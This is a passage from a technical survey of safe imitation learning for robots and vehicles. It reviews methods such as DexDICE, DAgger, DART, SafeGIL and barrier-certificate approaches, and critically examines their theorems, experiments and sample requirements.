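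The theorem also assumes, without proving it, that the policy never visits pairs outside the pool's distribution. A safety proof would have to show this for states that resemble none of the recordings.

### The DexDICE experiments

The benchmark has 38 simulated tasks, including robot navigation and driving. On each task, the methods learned from ten cautious recordings, ten high-scoring ones and the full pool. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost stayed within the limit, even if that cost was above zero.

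The comparison included ordinary behaviour cloning of the high-scoring recordings and DemoDICE-S, which tries to match both experts' distributions. It also included TraC, which learns from classified trajectories and here received estimated reward and cost labels. Adding up the three task families gives:

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
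| Behaviour cloning | 5 of 38 | 1 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 of 38 | 9 |
| TraC | 29 of 38 | 9 |
| DexDICE | 31 of 38 | 19 |

The last column counts ties for every method involved. DexDICE was no safer than DemoDICE-S by this measure, but it performed better while staying within the limit. This supports restricting the permitted pairs instead of matching the cautious expert's distribution.

On one of the seven tasks where DexDICE failed, its cost was twice the limit. When Seo and colleagues chose the best of six values of κ for each task afterwards, DexDICE met the limit on 36 tasks. But that choice requires measuring the finished policy's cost, and the method is meant for cases where no cost function exists.

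In tests on 11 tasks, the probability that the classifier scored a random safe example higher than a random unsafe one ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. It was higher than that of four standard methods on eight of the tasks. If a threshold accepted more than 99% of safe pairs and no unsafe ones, as the theorem describes, this probability would be above 0.99. Harmless steps within unsafe trajectories may account for part of the shortfall, since no classifier could tell them apart from safe ones.

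DexDICE struggled to stay within the cost limit when it had only two cautious recordings, because it could not estimate the permitted set reliably. It also struggled when only 5% of the fast recordings were safe, which left little overlap between the two experts.

In the hardware test, a wheeled robot had to drive past two obstacles to reach a goal. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, including ten deliberately cautious runs and ten deliberately aggressive ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came closer to an obstacle than the safety distance. A policy cloned from only the cautious runs reached the goal in eight trials, averaged 36.0 seconds when it succeeded and spent 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle, so copying only safe behaviour did not produce a safe policy. With only ten trials, the upper bound on the share of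 DexDICE runs with a violation is still about 26% at 95% confidence.

### Stopping at the edge

A likelihood threshold needs a rule for what happens when no permitted action is left, and the simplest is to stop. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems*, use this rule to speed up reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. They estimate from demonstrations how likely the expert is to visit each state during a run, then remove the rarest states, keeping the sum of the removed states' probabilities at or below ξ. In training, the run ends without further reward as soon as the agent enters a removed state.

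The expert enters a removed state in at most a fraction ξ of runs. If a run has H steps and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, ending it early loses at most H. This rule therefore lowers the expert's average total reward by at most ξH, which is 2 when H = 100 and ξ = 0.02. The best policy under the rule does at least as well as the expert would under it, so the same limit applies to how far that policy can fall below the expert's original average.

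Estimating the probabilities from recordings adds an error, and the resulting bound is very loose. With 64 states, it requires about 5.9 million recordings for an added error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, but a handful was enough in a simulated grid world. When Ainsworth and colleagues removed half of the grid world's states, the agent learned much faster and its final reward fell only slightly.

Stopping is harmless in this setting because it only resets a training run. The bound measures lost reward, and a stopped run receives zero reward, the same as a crashed one, so the bound does not establish whether a real machine would be safe after stopping.

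For a real machine, stopping is safe only if the system can reach a stopped state in time and remain there safely. A wheeled robot on level ground usually can. Once parked clear of obstacles, it stays where it is, so its position is forward invariant unless something moves towards it. But the model car described at the start needs about 1.1 metres to stop from its top speed. If the edge of the demonstrations is half a metre from a wall, a stop triggered there at full speed is too late to keep the car from hitting the wall.

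A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, because its wings produce enough lift only while it moves through the air. If its controls are switched off, its state keeps changing. Similarly, the controller in the one-dimensional system must keep applying u = −0.02 to hold x at 0.1. An aircraft therefore needs an active fallback, such as a controller that circles at a safe height until a pilot takes over or the aircraft can land. The fallback needs its own certified region, and the aircraft must be inside that region when the switch happens.

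In the four-state example, a likelihood score can't determine whether the robot should avoid D. If D is a parking bay, its share is low only because people stop recording once they have parked, and the Lyapunov density model would wrongly keep the robot from finishing its task. An engineer could fix this by recording the parked robot for longer or by marking D as a permitted end state. If D is a point in mid-air where the recordings happen to end, its low share is a good reason to stay away.

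Thresholds also raise false alarms. If a machine stopped whenever a threshold with κ = 1% rejected a pair, and the steps were independent, a safe run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one stop. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the rejections would cluster in fewer runs. An unnecessary stop may delay a warehouse robot by a few minutes, but each false alarm in an aircraft triggers a change of controller in flight, which carries its own risks.

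## Adding demonstrations near the edge

Shrinking, padding, tighter constraints and likelihood thresholds all exclude states from which the system could have recovered. Engineers can instead extend the demonstrations by recording how the expert returns from states beyond their edge. In the one-dimensional system, a demonstration starting at x = 0.5 passes through 0.4, 0.28 and 0.14 before it enters the range the original recordings cover.

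Unlike an unsafe label, a demonstration includes an action that a clone can copy. A sample labeled unsafe at 0.12, in the layer N, only makes the barrier function negative there. A demonstration from 0.12 includes the action −0.084, which brings the system back to 0.06. But someone has to bring the system to 0.12 first, whereas a computer can generate the label without moving the machine.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

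DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the expert's actions in the states that the clone reaches:

1. Train a clone on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the clone and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new clone on everything and return to step 2.

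After the last round, the engineer keeps the clone that performs best on validation data. In early rounds, the expert can control the system for a random share of the steps, because a poor first clone may otherwise visit states that later clones never reach.

The weak clone u = −0.15x drifts from 0.1 to about 0.27 in 20 steps. The expert labels every state along the way with u = −0.7x, so one round of labeling moves the edge of the data from 0.1 to about 0.27.

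Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the clones has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy in the family, averaged over the states from all rounds, and u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. This version of the result assumes unlimited runs in each round. The bound is also weak if the expert cannot repair a mistake. An action that takes the one-dimensional system past 1.0 can add a cost at every later step, so u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically in T.

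### Adding noise while the expert acts

DAgger is hard for a human expert, who has to name the right steering angle for a car that someone else is driving. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) leaves the expert in control and adds random noise to the expert's actions. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, and the recordings include those corrections.

The noise should resemble the errors the clone will make, but those errors are unknown before training, so DART works in rounds. It trains a clone on the data collected so far, compares the clone's actions with the expert's on the recorded states, and gives the noise the same typical size and direction as the differences between them. It then rescales the noise to match a guess of the final clone's total error.

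If the clone's action in the one-dimensional system is typically wrong by 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The recorded states then stay scattered around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.012, instead of shrinking to it. The outer edge hardly moves, however, because from x = 0.1 only a push of more than 0.05, or five standard deviations, would take the next state past 0.1. For a car following a lane, the same scatter would widen the covered strip on both sides of the path.

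In a physical test, four people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, and DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. The supporting theory is weaker than this result. Laskey and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the demonstrations closer to the clone's own runs, as measured by how likely the expert is to take the clone's actions. But a noise-free expert never takes the clone's wrong actions, so even a poorly chosen amount of noise counts as an improvement by this measure. The proof also assumes that noise does not change how the expert acts, which they acknowledge may be false for people.

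### How far the data must spread

Simchowitz and colleagues give a condition under which errors in plain behaviour cloning do not grow exponentially. At every step after the first, the expert's states must have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a rate of at most L inside some convex region. The probability that the expert's state lies outside this region, or within σ₀ of its border, must be at most ε.

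The expert must also stabilise the system, although the system may be unstable by itself. Both policies must be deterministic, smooth and bounded, and the clone's error on the demonstrations must be below a threshold that tightens as L grows. The learner does not need to know the dynamics. Under these conditions, the clone's extra cost over T steps is at most

constant × T × (error on the demonstrations + √ε).

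The bound grows linearly with T, but the √ε factor means that states near the edge can add a lot to it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T√ε is 10. The constant multiplying it is at least 8, so the bound is at least 80, while the largest possible cost is 100. Reducing T√ε to 0.1 at the same T would require an ε of one in a million.

Competent experts tend not to produce the spread of states that the condition requires. After ten steps in the one-dimensional system, all the recorded states lie within 0.0001 of zero, so strips of that width at the two ends contain all of them. In the pair of two-dimensional systems with identical demonstrations, p stays at exactly zero, so the states have no density. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest random exploration noise as one way to get this spread, provided that the actions can move the system in every direction.

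### Noisy execution with clean records

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a simple method. The engineer collects some demonstrations without noise. In the others, the machine executes the expert's action plus a random push of size at most σ, but the recording contains the action the expert intended. The engineer then trains the clone on all the demonstrations using ordinary behaviour cloning. Unlike DAgger and DART, the method needs only one round of data collection and never runs a partly trained clone.

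Suppose the expert chooses −0.07 at x = 0.1 and the random push is 0.03. The system moves to 0.08 instead of 0.05, and the expert's next action is −0.056. The recording contains the pairs (0.1, −0.07) and (0.08, −0.056). Recording the executed action, −0.04, would teach the clone a correction that is too weak.

A single noisy step is enough to distinguish the two systems, whose demonstrations are identical without noise. If a push moves p to 0.01 while q is zero, the expert's u is −0.0125 in System 1 and about 0.0094 in System 2.

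A clone's errors enter the system through its actions, as the noise does, so the noise explores most in the directions where errors grow fastest. The data doesn't have to cover directions that neither the noise nor the errors can reach.

The clean demonstrations are necessary because pushes that average to zero can still shift the average path of a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that one clean demonstration would tell apart perfectly. With only noisy demonstrations, any learning method has an error of at least a constant times σ⁴ when the action has many dimensions, unless it has an enormous number of demonstrations.

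Their main theorem assumes that the expert stabilises the system, that the expert, the clone and the dynamics are smooth, and that σ is below a limit set by the smoothness. If half the demonstrations are noisy, the trajectory error is at most

constant × (T/σ²) × error on the combined demonstrations.

For T = 100 and σ = 0.1, the factor T/σ² is 10,000, which is still large, but it grows linearly with the horizon T rather than exponentially. Doubling the noise σ, up to the limit, divides the factor by four. Under mild further conditions, T and σ no longer matter once there is enough data.

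On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, simple noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than either. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor runs by DAgger's clones and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. Large noise improved performance when they recorded the intended actions, but was catastrophic when they recorded the executed ones. They caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots.

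### Action chunking without new data

For systems that are stable without control, the same paper proves that action chunking can replace the extra data. If each chunk is long enough, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on ordinary demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

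The theorem assumes that the clone's action chunks match what some policy would do while stabilising some model of the system. Surprisingly, this model need not resemble the real system, where errors fade because the system is itself stable. Zhang and colleagues do not settle how best to make a trained network meet this assumption.

Chunking means executing several predicted actions before observing the state again. On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, it greatly improved the success rate with 100 demonstrations. Predicting several actions but executing only the first had little lasting effect, so the benefit came from acting without feedback. In HalfCheetah, which is unstable without control, chunking was disastrous.

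### Steering the expert toward danger

Random noise mostly produces states near the expert's usual path. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the clone's future errors as an adversary that pushes the system toward failure. The method adds the worst such push to the expert's action and records how the expert responds.

The calculation extends the Hamilton–Jacobi reachability described earlier by adding a disturbance d, of size at most D, to the controller's action u. Each state's value V is how close the system would come to failure if the controller always chose the best u and an adversary always chose the worst d. At each step, SafeGIL applies the disturbance that lowers V fastest. It draws D at random between zero and a maximum so that the disturbances vary in strength.

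In the one-dimensional system, the worst disturbance always points outward. With D = 0.1, it cancels half of the controller's strongest correction, so the controller can hold the system only up to x = 0.5 instead of 1.0. Under a constant push of this size, the expert's rule makes the next state 0.5x + 0.1, so the state approaches 0.2 and the demonstrations now include corrections almost that far out.

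Ciftci and colleagues tested SafeGIL on three tasks:

- A simulated wheeled robot had to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal. The expert was a planning program.
- A simulated aircraft had to taxi along a runway. The expert knew the exact position, but the clone saw only camera images.
- A real Crazyflie drone had to fly between cylinders, after learning from a person with a game controller.

Ordinary clones of the human pilot crashed in 11 of 20 drone flights, and SafeGIL clones in none. As with the race car's 20 trials, the true crash rate for the SafeGIL clones could still be as high as about 14%.

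The team also added a safety filter to the ordinary drone clone, using the same approximate model that SafeGIL used to choose its disturbances. In one obstacle layout, the filtered drone still crashed in 40% of flights because the model ignored the delay before the drone tilts. SafeGIL doesn't prove that the clone is safe either, but a model error matters less there because it makes the disturbances less informative without affecting the clone's control in flight.

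### Finding the worst push by simulation

Grid-based reachability requires a formula for the dynamics and becomes impractical beyond five or six state dimensions. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) introduce MPC-SafeGIL, which instead uses a form of model predictive control that needs only a simulator.

The algorithm relies on a shortcut for systems in which the action enters the dynamics linearly. The worst disturbance, of size D, always opposes the best safe action, which effectively lowers the controller's action limit by D. For example, a limit of 0.2 with D = 0.1 becomes a limit of 0.1. The algorithm simulates hundreds of random action sequences under the reduced limit, averages those that stay farthest from failure, and takes the first action of the average. It then applies a disturbance of size D in the opposite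 direction.

To check the approximation, Qiu and colleagues compared its disturbances with those from the grid method at 100,000 random states of a simple car. The mean squared difference was 0.19, which they describe as low. But each disturbance was either 0.5 or −0.5, so the squared difference is 1 wherever the two methods disagree. If the figure uses the same units, their disturbances had opposite signs in about 19% of the states.

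The main tests involved a simulated four-legged robot, a simulated race car and a Crazyflie drone. In simulation, 73% of the drone's runs with MPC-SafeGIL were safe, compared with 41% for behaviour cloning. In real flights from 12 starting positions, MPC-SafeGIL completed nine runs without a collision and behaviour cloning completed three. If the two methods were equally safe and the flights independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time.

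The drone failures included a clear case of an uncovered state. The ordinary clone correctly backed away from an obstacle but then kept flying backwards, even when nothing blocked the way ahead. Its demonstrations contained few examples of fast backward flight. MPC-SafeGIL had pushed the simulated expert into such situations, so its clone learned to turn and continue.

Larger disturbances made the clones safer in all three tests that varied the maximum:

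| Task | Measure | Smallest maximum | Middle maximum | Largest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, SafeGIL | Collisions | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| Taxiing aircraft, SafeGIL | Runs off the runway | 66% | 63% | 11% |
| Four-legged robot, MPC-SafeGIL | Collisions | 37% | 34% | 19% |

The maximum disturbance was 20%, 40% or 60% of the action limit for the wheeled robot, 10%, 30% or 50% for the aircraft, and 30%, 50% or 70% for the four-legged robot. Greater safety came with somewhat worse task performance. For the wheeled robot, the average cost of a safe run rose by 6% from the smallest maximum to the largest. For the aircraft, the mean squared distance from the centreline rose from 9.5 to 14.1.

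### Random and targeted disturbances

Two outward pushes of 0.1 move x in the one-dimensional system from 0.1 to 0.15 and then to 0.175. If each push is instead drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, x is above 0.15 after two steps in only 1.6% of cases. An engineer would therefore need about 64 random attempts, on average, to record a state above 0.15, compared with one targeted attempt.

The experiments mostly support this. Ciftci and colleagues found that, with the same number of demonstrations, SafeGIL made the wheeled robot safer, while Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not. For the four-legged robot, Qiu and colleagues found that MPC-SafeGIL helped the most, DART helped somewhat, and Gaussian and uniform noise didn't help.

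Random noise helped in the race car task, where small deviations at high speed already produce varied states. On a track not used for training, the car travelled an average of 68 metres with MPC-SafeGIL, 49 with Gaussian noise and 43 with uniform noise. On the training track, DAgger did worse than plain behaviour cloning because the scripted expert's actions were poor away from its usual path.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who study how closely a clone follows the expert. Random noise near the expert's path helps with that, but collisions depend on a few dangerous states that such noise may rarely reach. Targeting those states requires knowing what counts as failure and having a model or simulator, neither of which is needed to add random noise. The team that developed the targeted methods also ran the comparisons.

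Engineers can also use certificates to choose where to collect data. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) learn one cautious and one generous barrier certificate and generate training states that lie between them. After a simulated four-legged robot trained on these states, their lower bound on its probability of a safety violation fell from 11% to 9%, and their upper bound fell from 41% to 18%. Because the method uses reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover corrections by trial and error instead of copying them from an expert.

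### The risk of collecting the data

Recording recoveries exposes the machine, and sometimes a person, to the danger the recordings are meant to prevent. Laskey and colleagues make this objection to DAgger, which lets partly trained policies control the system. On a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the expert. DART, which keeps the expert in control but adds noise, reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. Reward is a rough measure of danger, but the gap suggests that an expert who stays in control can demonstrate corrections with much less risk.

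Targeted disturbances make the problem harder because they are meant to bring the system close to failure. In the one-dimensional system, the expert can withstand a constant outward push of up to about 0.143. A slightly stronger push of 0.15 takes x from 0.1 past the recovery limit of 1.0 on the 21st step. Both SafeGIL papers warn that excessive disturbances lead to states the expert cannot recover from. Recordings of these failures contain no successful correction to learn.

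Randomizing the size of each push reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Ciftci and colleagues also suggest running a safety filter during collection to catch cases that the expert cannot handle. Qiu and colleagues collected their drone demonstrations in simulation, where crashes are harmless, and used the real drone only to test the clone. That approach requires a simulator good enough for the corrections to work on the real drone.

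### The new edge

New demonstrations move the edge of the data outward but do not remove it. If engineers extend the demonstrations from 0.1 to 0.2, the data still do not determine what the clone does at 0.21. But a proof need not depend on that state, because the certified region can still end at 0.1, where the border states now have recorded neighbours on both sides.

Zhang and colleagues make this reply more precise by proving that the clone never leaves a narrow tube around the expert's path if its error throughout the tube is small enough relative to the tube's width. The constraint-tightening example was a simple case, in which an error of 0.01 required a margin of 0.02. The demonstrations have to cover only the tube, because the clone never reaches states outside it.

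The reply is weaker if engineers extend the certified region along with the demonstrations. The table shows the largest outward error that the one-dimensional system can tolerate under the expert's rule when both end at the same place:

| Shared edge | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

Extending the region up to x = 0.286 makes it more tolerant of cloning error, because the expert's correction grows with x. Beyond that point the expert is already applying its maximum correction, and the system's own growth offsets more and more of it. Demonstrations from 0.9 are still useful as a reserve around a smaller certified region, but a region that itself extends to 0.9 would need a clone accurate to within 0.02 at its border. Past 1.0, the expert has no recovery to demonstrate.

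## The cost of margins in high dimensions and with camera images

Five samples were enough to show that a function is positive on the whole demonstrated range of the one-dimensional system. Most machines have more state variables. Two aircraft at the same height have six, two coordinates and a heading each, and a drone usually has twelve. With every added variable, a proof needs many more samples, and a margin of the same width takes up a larger share of the region.

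### Sample counts

Robey and colleagues state that covering a region of diameter r in d dimensions takes on the order of (r/epsilon)^d samples. If 60 points cover a line, a square needs 60 rows of 60, and a cube needs 60 such squares.

The table uses r = 1 and epsilon = 1/60, about the value in the planar ring experiment. It also shows the epsilon for a million evenly spaced samples, and how much of a unit cube would remain after removing a strip of that width along every face.

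| Dimensions | Samples for epsilon = 1/60 | Epsilon with a million samples | Share of the cube that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 0.001 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 13 million | 0.03 | 77% |
| 6 | 47 billion | 0.1 | 26% |
| 12 | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.3 | 0.0006% |

An expert who produced 50 new states per second would need about 30 years to record 47 billion. Halving epsilon multiplies the number of states by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

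These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Robey and colleagues suggest placing samples on a grid or drawing them at random, but random samples leave gaps. Getting at least one random sample in each of 3,600 equal cells takes about 32,000 draws on average.

The unsafe layer around the region needs samples too. A six-dimensional cube has 12 faces, each with five dimensions, so covering them all with a single sheet of samples takes about 9.3 billion points. A computer can generate these without an expert, but training still has to evaluate the barrier function at each one.

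### The small region that experts use

Robey and colleagues reply that experts visit only a small part of the space, so the region to cover has a much smaller diameter. If r falls from 1 to 0.1, the six-dimensional count falls from 47 billion to about 47,000.

However, a small region can be too thin to certify. Suppose the demonstrations follow a single path of length 1 through six-dimensional space. About 60 samples cover it, and the demonstrated region D is a tube of radius ε. Every recorded state on the path lies within ε + ε̄ of an unsafe sample, where ε̄ is the spacing of the unsafe samples. The buffer in the theorem is always wider than this distance, so the positivity constraint applies nowhere and the theorem guarantees no minimum certified region.

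The demonstrations therefore have to spread sideways as well. Covering a tube that is five epsilon wide in each of the other five directions takes on the order of 60 × 5⁵ = 187,500 samples, and a strip one epsilon wide along the tube's sides makes up 92% of its volume. Widening the tube to ten epsilon reduces the strip's share to 67% but raises the number of samples to 6 million.

Narrowing the region reduces the number of samples needed, but it leaves a larger share of the region close to the border, where competent experts spend little time and the guarantee leaves the least room for error. Engineers would have to push the expert off the path in many different directions to collect the missing data there.

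Robey and colleagues propose that future work guarantee safety for "typical" behaviours instead of covering the space uniformly. This would need less data, but the guarantee would cover only typical behaviour. A system that behaves typically in 99% of runs can still fail in the other 1%, which are likely to include the runs that reach the edge.

### Lipschitz constants of neural networks

The sample counts assume that the engineer knows how steep the learned function can be. For a weighted sum of random cosine waves, like the one in the planar experiment, Robey and colleagues derive a formula:

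L ≤ √2 × σ × (1 + √(n/ℓ) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/ℓ)) × length of the weight vector.

Here n is the number of state dimensions, ℓ the number of waves, σ the spread of their frequencies and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. With two dimensions, 200 waves, σ = 1.2 and δ = 1%, L is at most about 2.2 times the length of the weight vector. Searching for the function with the smallest weights therefore also keeps the bound low.

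The exact Lipschitz constant is harder to find for neural networks. Many consist of units that pass positive inputs on unchanged (active) and output zero for negative inputs (inactive). Each combination of active and inactive units can give the network a different slope. With 128 units there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, and the exact constant depends on the steepest slope that some input produces.

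Multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors gives a quick upper bound on the constant. This bound can be far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most may have little effect on the next layer's output. Suppose the first layer triples one number and halves another, and the second layer discards the tripled number and doubles the halved one. The true constant is at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the product bound is 3 × 2 = 6.

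If the bound is six times too high, the engineer can compensate by either placing samples six times closer together or making the slacks six times larger. The closer spacing takes 36 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 47,000 times as many in six. In the one-dimensional example, with samples covering a distance of 0.01, the larger slacks would both be about 0.06. A function whose true slope is 1 needs a distance of 0.12 to fall from 0.06 to −0.06. Because the unsafe samples are at −0.12 and 0.12, the buffer would take up the entire demonstrated range.

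Robey and colleagues recommend a 2019 method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. It accounts for how pairs of units constrain each other, which gives a more accurate upper bound. At the time, the method didn't bound how quickly the slope of h changes, so for the derivative constraint engineers still had to sample the trained function.

Unlike the product bound, sampling can underestimate a function's maximum steepness but never overestimate it. For example, the expert's clipped rule has a slope of −0.7 near the origin, but sampling it only between x = 0.3 and x = 1 gives a slope of zero. An overestimate makes the certified region smaller than necessary, while an underestimate can lead to certifying states that the proof doesn't cover.

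### Two aircraft in six dimensions

Robey and colleagues also applied their method to two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 apart while flying to their targets. The minimum speed was 0.1, so an aircraft couldn't avoid a collision by stopping.

An automatic expert, which combined a planning program with a hand-written barrier function, supplied demonstrations from 400 random safe starting states. People supplied a second data set by steering both aircraft in a web-based simulator.

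This is very little data for six dimensions. Even if each of the 400 runs provided 200 states, and all the states were evenly spaced, epsilon would be about 15% of the region's diameter. The targets are ten units apart, so for a region ten units across, epsilon would be about 1.5, which is three times the required separation.

The experiment avoids part of this problem by using knowledge of where the danger is. It takes unsafe samples from states where the aircraft are at most 0.55 apart, and additional safe samples from states where they are 1.5 to 2.5 apart. The padding is therefore a strip of 0.05 around the collision zone rather than a layer around the demonstrations. This needs far fewer samples but loses the proof's guarantee that the system stays within the demonstrated region.

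In the theorem, the slacks depend on the sample spacing and the Lipschitz constants, but here Robey and colleagues chose them by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping one that worked well. This gave γ_safe = 3, γ_unsafe = 0.5 and γ_dyn = 0.05.

To meet the first two, h must fall by 3.5 as the separation shrinks from 1.5 to 0.55, an average slope of about 3.7. At that slope, h can rise from −0.5 to zero over a distance of 0.14, so the unsafe samples could not leave a gap larger than that.

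In the tests, the aircraft started on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1, facing each other. They would have collided under the planning program alone. Functions learned from either data set kept them apart in every run shown, although the hand-written function let them pass closer to each other.

Robey and colleagues say this "experimentally validates" forward invariance, which is too strong. The starting states differ only in the direction of approach, so the runs test a one-dimensional slice of the six-dimensional space. The researchers report checking the theorem's conditions only for the planar example. The runs are good evidence that the learned function handles head-on encounters, but they don't certify that any region is forward invariant.

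Engineers could reduce the number of samples needed by exploiting symmetry. Whether the aircraft collide depends on their relative position and heading, which can be described with three numbers instead of six. With epsilon at 1/60 of the diameter, covering this smaller space would take about 216,000 samples instead of 47 billion.

### What distance means for images

With a camera, the engineer also has to decide which images count as close. Pixel distance is a poor measure. Suppose a greyscale image has 100 by 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10. A small obstacle that changes 25 pixels from black to white moves it by only 5. If epsilon is large enough for the brighter image to count as familiar, the image with the obstacle will too.

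Lindemann and colleagues assume that each image determines the state, so they don't have to compare images directly. They prove that if the demonstrated states are dense enough, the demonstrated images are too. Suppose the image changes by at most 200 per unit of state, epsilon is 0.01, and the estimated states are off by at most 0.005. Then every image from the region lies within 200 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 3 of a demonstrated one. The number of samples needed depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels.

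This works only if nothing except the state changes the image. Rain, shadows and other cars each add variables, and the demonstrations would have to cover them too.

In the camera version of Lindemann and colleagues' driving experiment, the margin allowed the image network an error of up to 0.1. They report the network's accuracy on its training images, but the margin depends on its accuracy on new images.

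### The execution guarantee

In their May 2026 study, Ahmed and colleagues use the cloned policy's own vision network to decide which states are familiar. They call a policy's performance within the resulting region an "execution guarantee". The method needs no model of the robot's dynamics and works in four steps:

1. Generate new camera positions and angles by slightly changing those in the demonstrations, and discard any that are too close to the table or tilt the gripper too far.
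2. Score whether the goal object is visible. The score is highest at the centre of the image, decreases towards the edges and is zero outside the image.
3. Score whether the view is recognisable. The algorithm builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from demonstration images and renders the view from the new position. The policy's vision network turns this view into 512 numbers, called features, which the algorithm compares with those of the demonstrations.
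4. Multiply the two scores to get h.

The comparison uses the *Mahalanobis distance* D, which measures how far a view is from the average demonstration relative to how much the demonstrations vary in that direction. The recognisability score is e^(−D²/2).

The paper's formulas need corrections to work as described. The paper defines the safe region as the states where h is at least zero, but h is a product of two non-negative scores, so it is never negative and every state counts as safe. Subtracting a threshold from the product would fix this.

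The recognisability score also has the wrong scale. The average of D² over the images that define the reference distribution always equals the number of features, here 512. A demonstration image with that average D² would score e^(−256), or about 10⁻¹¹¹, although the paper says familiar views score close to 1.

The visibility score is positive just inside the edge of the image and zero just outside it, so a tiny turn of the camera can make the score jump. No Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump, although the paper calls the score "piecewise" Lipschitz. The safe region is supposed to end at these jumps when the goal goes out of view.

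### The sign of the recovery constraint

The recovery controller is a safety filter based on h. The paper prints its constraint on the action u as

(slope of h) × u ≤ αh.

The sign is wrong. At the border h is zero, so the constraint forbids any action that raises h. It would stop the robot from moving back into the region but not from leaving it. This contradicts the paper's own version of Nagumo's condition, which requires h to increase at the border. The usual constraint is

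(slope of h) × u ≥ −αh.

For example, let h = 0.08 − |x|, let u be the velocity, and set α = 1. At x = 0.06, h is 0.02 and its slope is −1. The printed constraint allows any u ≥ −0.02, so it limits inward but not outward motion. The usual constraint allows any u ≤ 0.02, which limits outward motion as intended.

The same sign appears in the paper's summary of the algorithm. The sign is probably a mistake in the text and not in the software, because a controller that pushed the arm out of the region would be unlikely to raise success rates as much as they rose in the experiments.

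### Results on the robot arm

Ahmed and colleagues tested a standard diffusion policy and a variant called Crossway Diffusion. The simulated robot arm had to lift an object, and the real arm had to pick up a piece of candy and drop it into a bin. The cluttered versions of these tasks added similar-looking objects. The ranges below cover three sets of runs.

| Task | Policy | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
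|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, uncluttered | Crossway | 0.91–0.93 | 1.00 |
| Simulation, uncluttered | Standard | 0.40–0.70 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Simulation, cluttered | Crossway | 0.48–0.52 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Simulation, cluttered | Standard | 0.75–0.80 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Real arm, uncluttered | Crossway | 0.55–0.62 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Real arm, uncluttered | Standard | 0.65–0.70 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Real arm, cluttered | Crossway | 0.50–0.60 | 0.82–0.84 |
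| Real arm, cluttered | Standard | 0.65–0.70 | 0.86 |

Recovery helped in every case, but the paper's text gives 20, 30 and 50 real runs per set, while its results table gives 60, 100 and 120. This discrepancy affects how strong the evidence is. If recovery made no difference, a gap as large as 0.55 against 0.85 would occur about 8% of the time with 20 runs each, but less than 0.1% of the time with 60.

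The controller may also help for a reason unrelated to staying near the demonstrations. The camera is on the robot's hand, and the visibility score is highest when the goal is in the centre of the image, so raising h can steer the hand towards the object. Comparing the method with a simple controller that only centres the object would show how much this steering contributes.

### What the word "guarantee" means here

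Ahmed and colleagues say a policy has an execution guarantee if it achieves its maximum possible success rate when it starts in the region. Nobody knows that maximum, so they use the best success rate they observed without recovery in its place. A policy that succeeds in 62% of runs could therefore have a guarantee of 62%.

This reference value isn't a true maximum, because recovery raised the Crossway policy's success rate on the uncluttered real task to 87%. Success with recovery can also fall below the reference value. In simulation, the Crossway policy with recovery succeeded in 90% of runs with both disturbances and an unfamiliar object, compared with its best rate of 93% under normal conditions without recovery.

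The paper also makes a stronger claim, that a policy which stays in the region will eventually reach the goal because the goal remains visible and recognisable there. But a robot can recognise an object and still fail to grasp it, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model whether a grasp is possible. They also report that runs with recovery stayed entirely within the region. If so, the real runs that failed are counterexamples to the claim.

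The success rate measures only whether the robot completed the task, so a run in which the arm knocked over a glass on the way to the bin could still count as a success.

### Filters that measure the model's uncertainty

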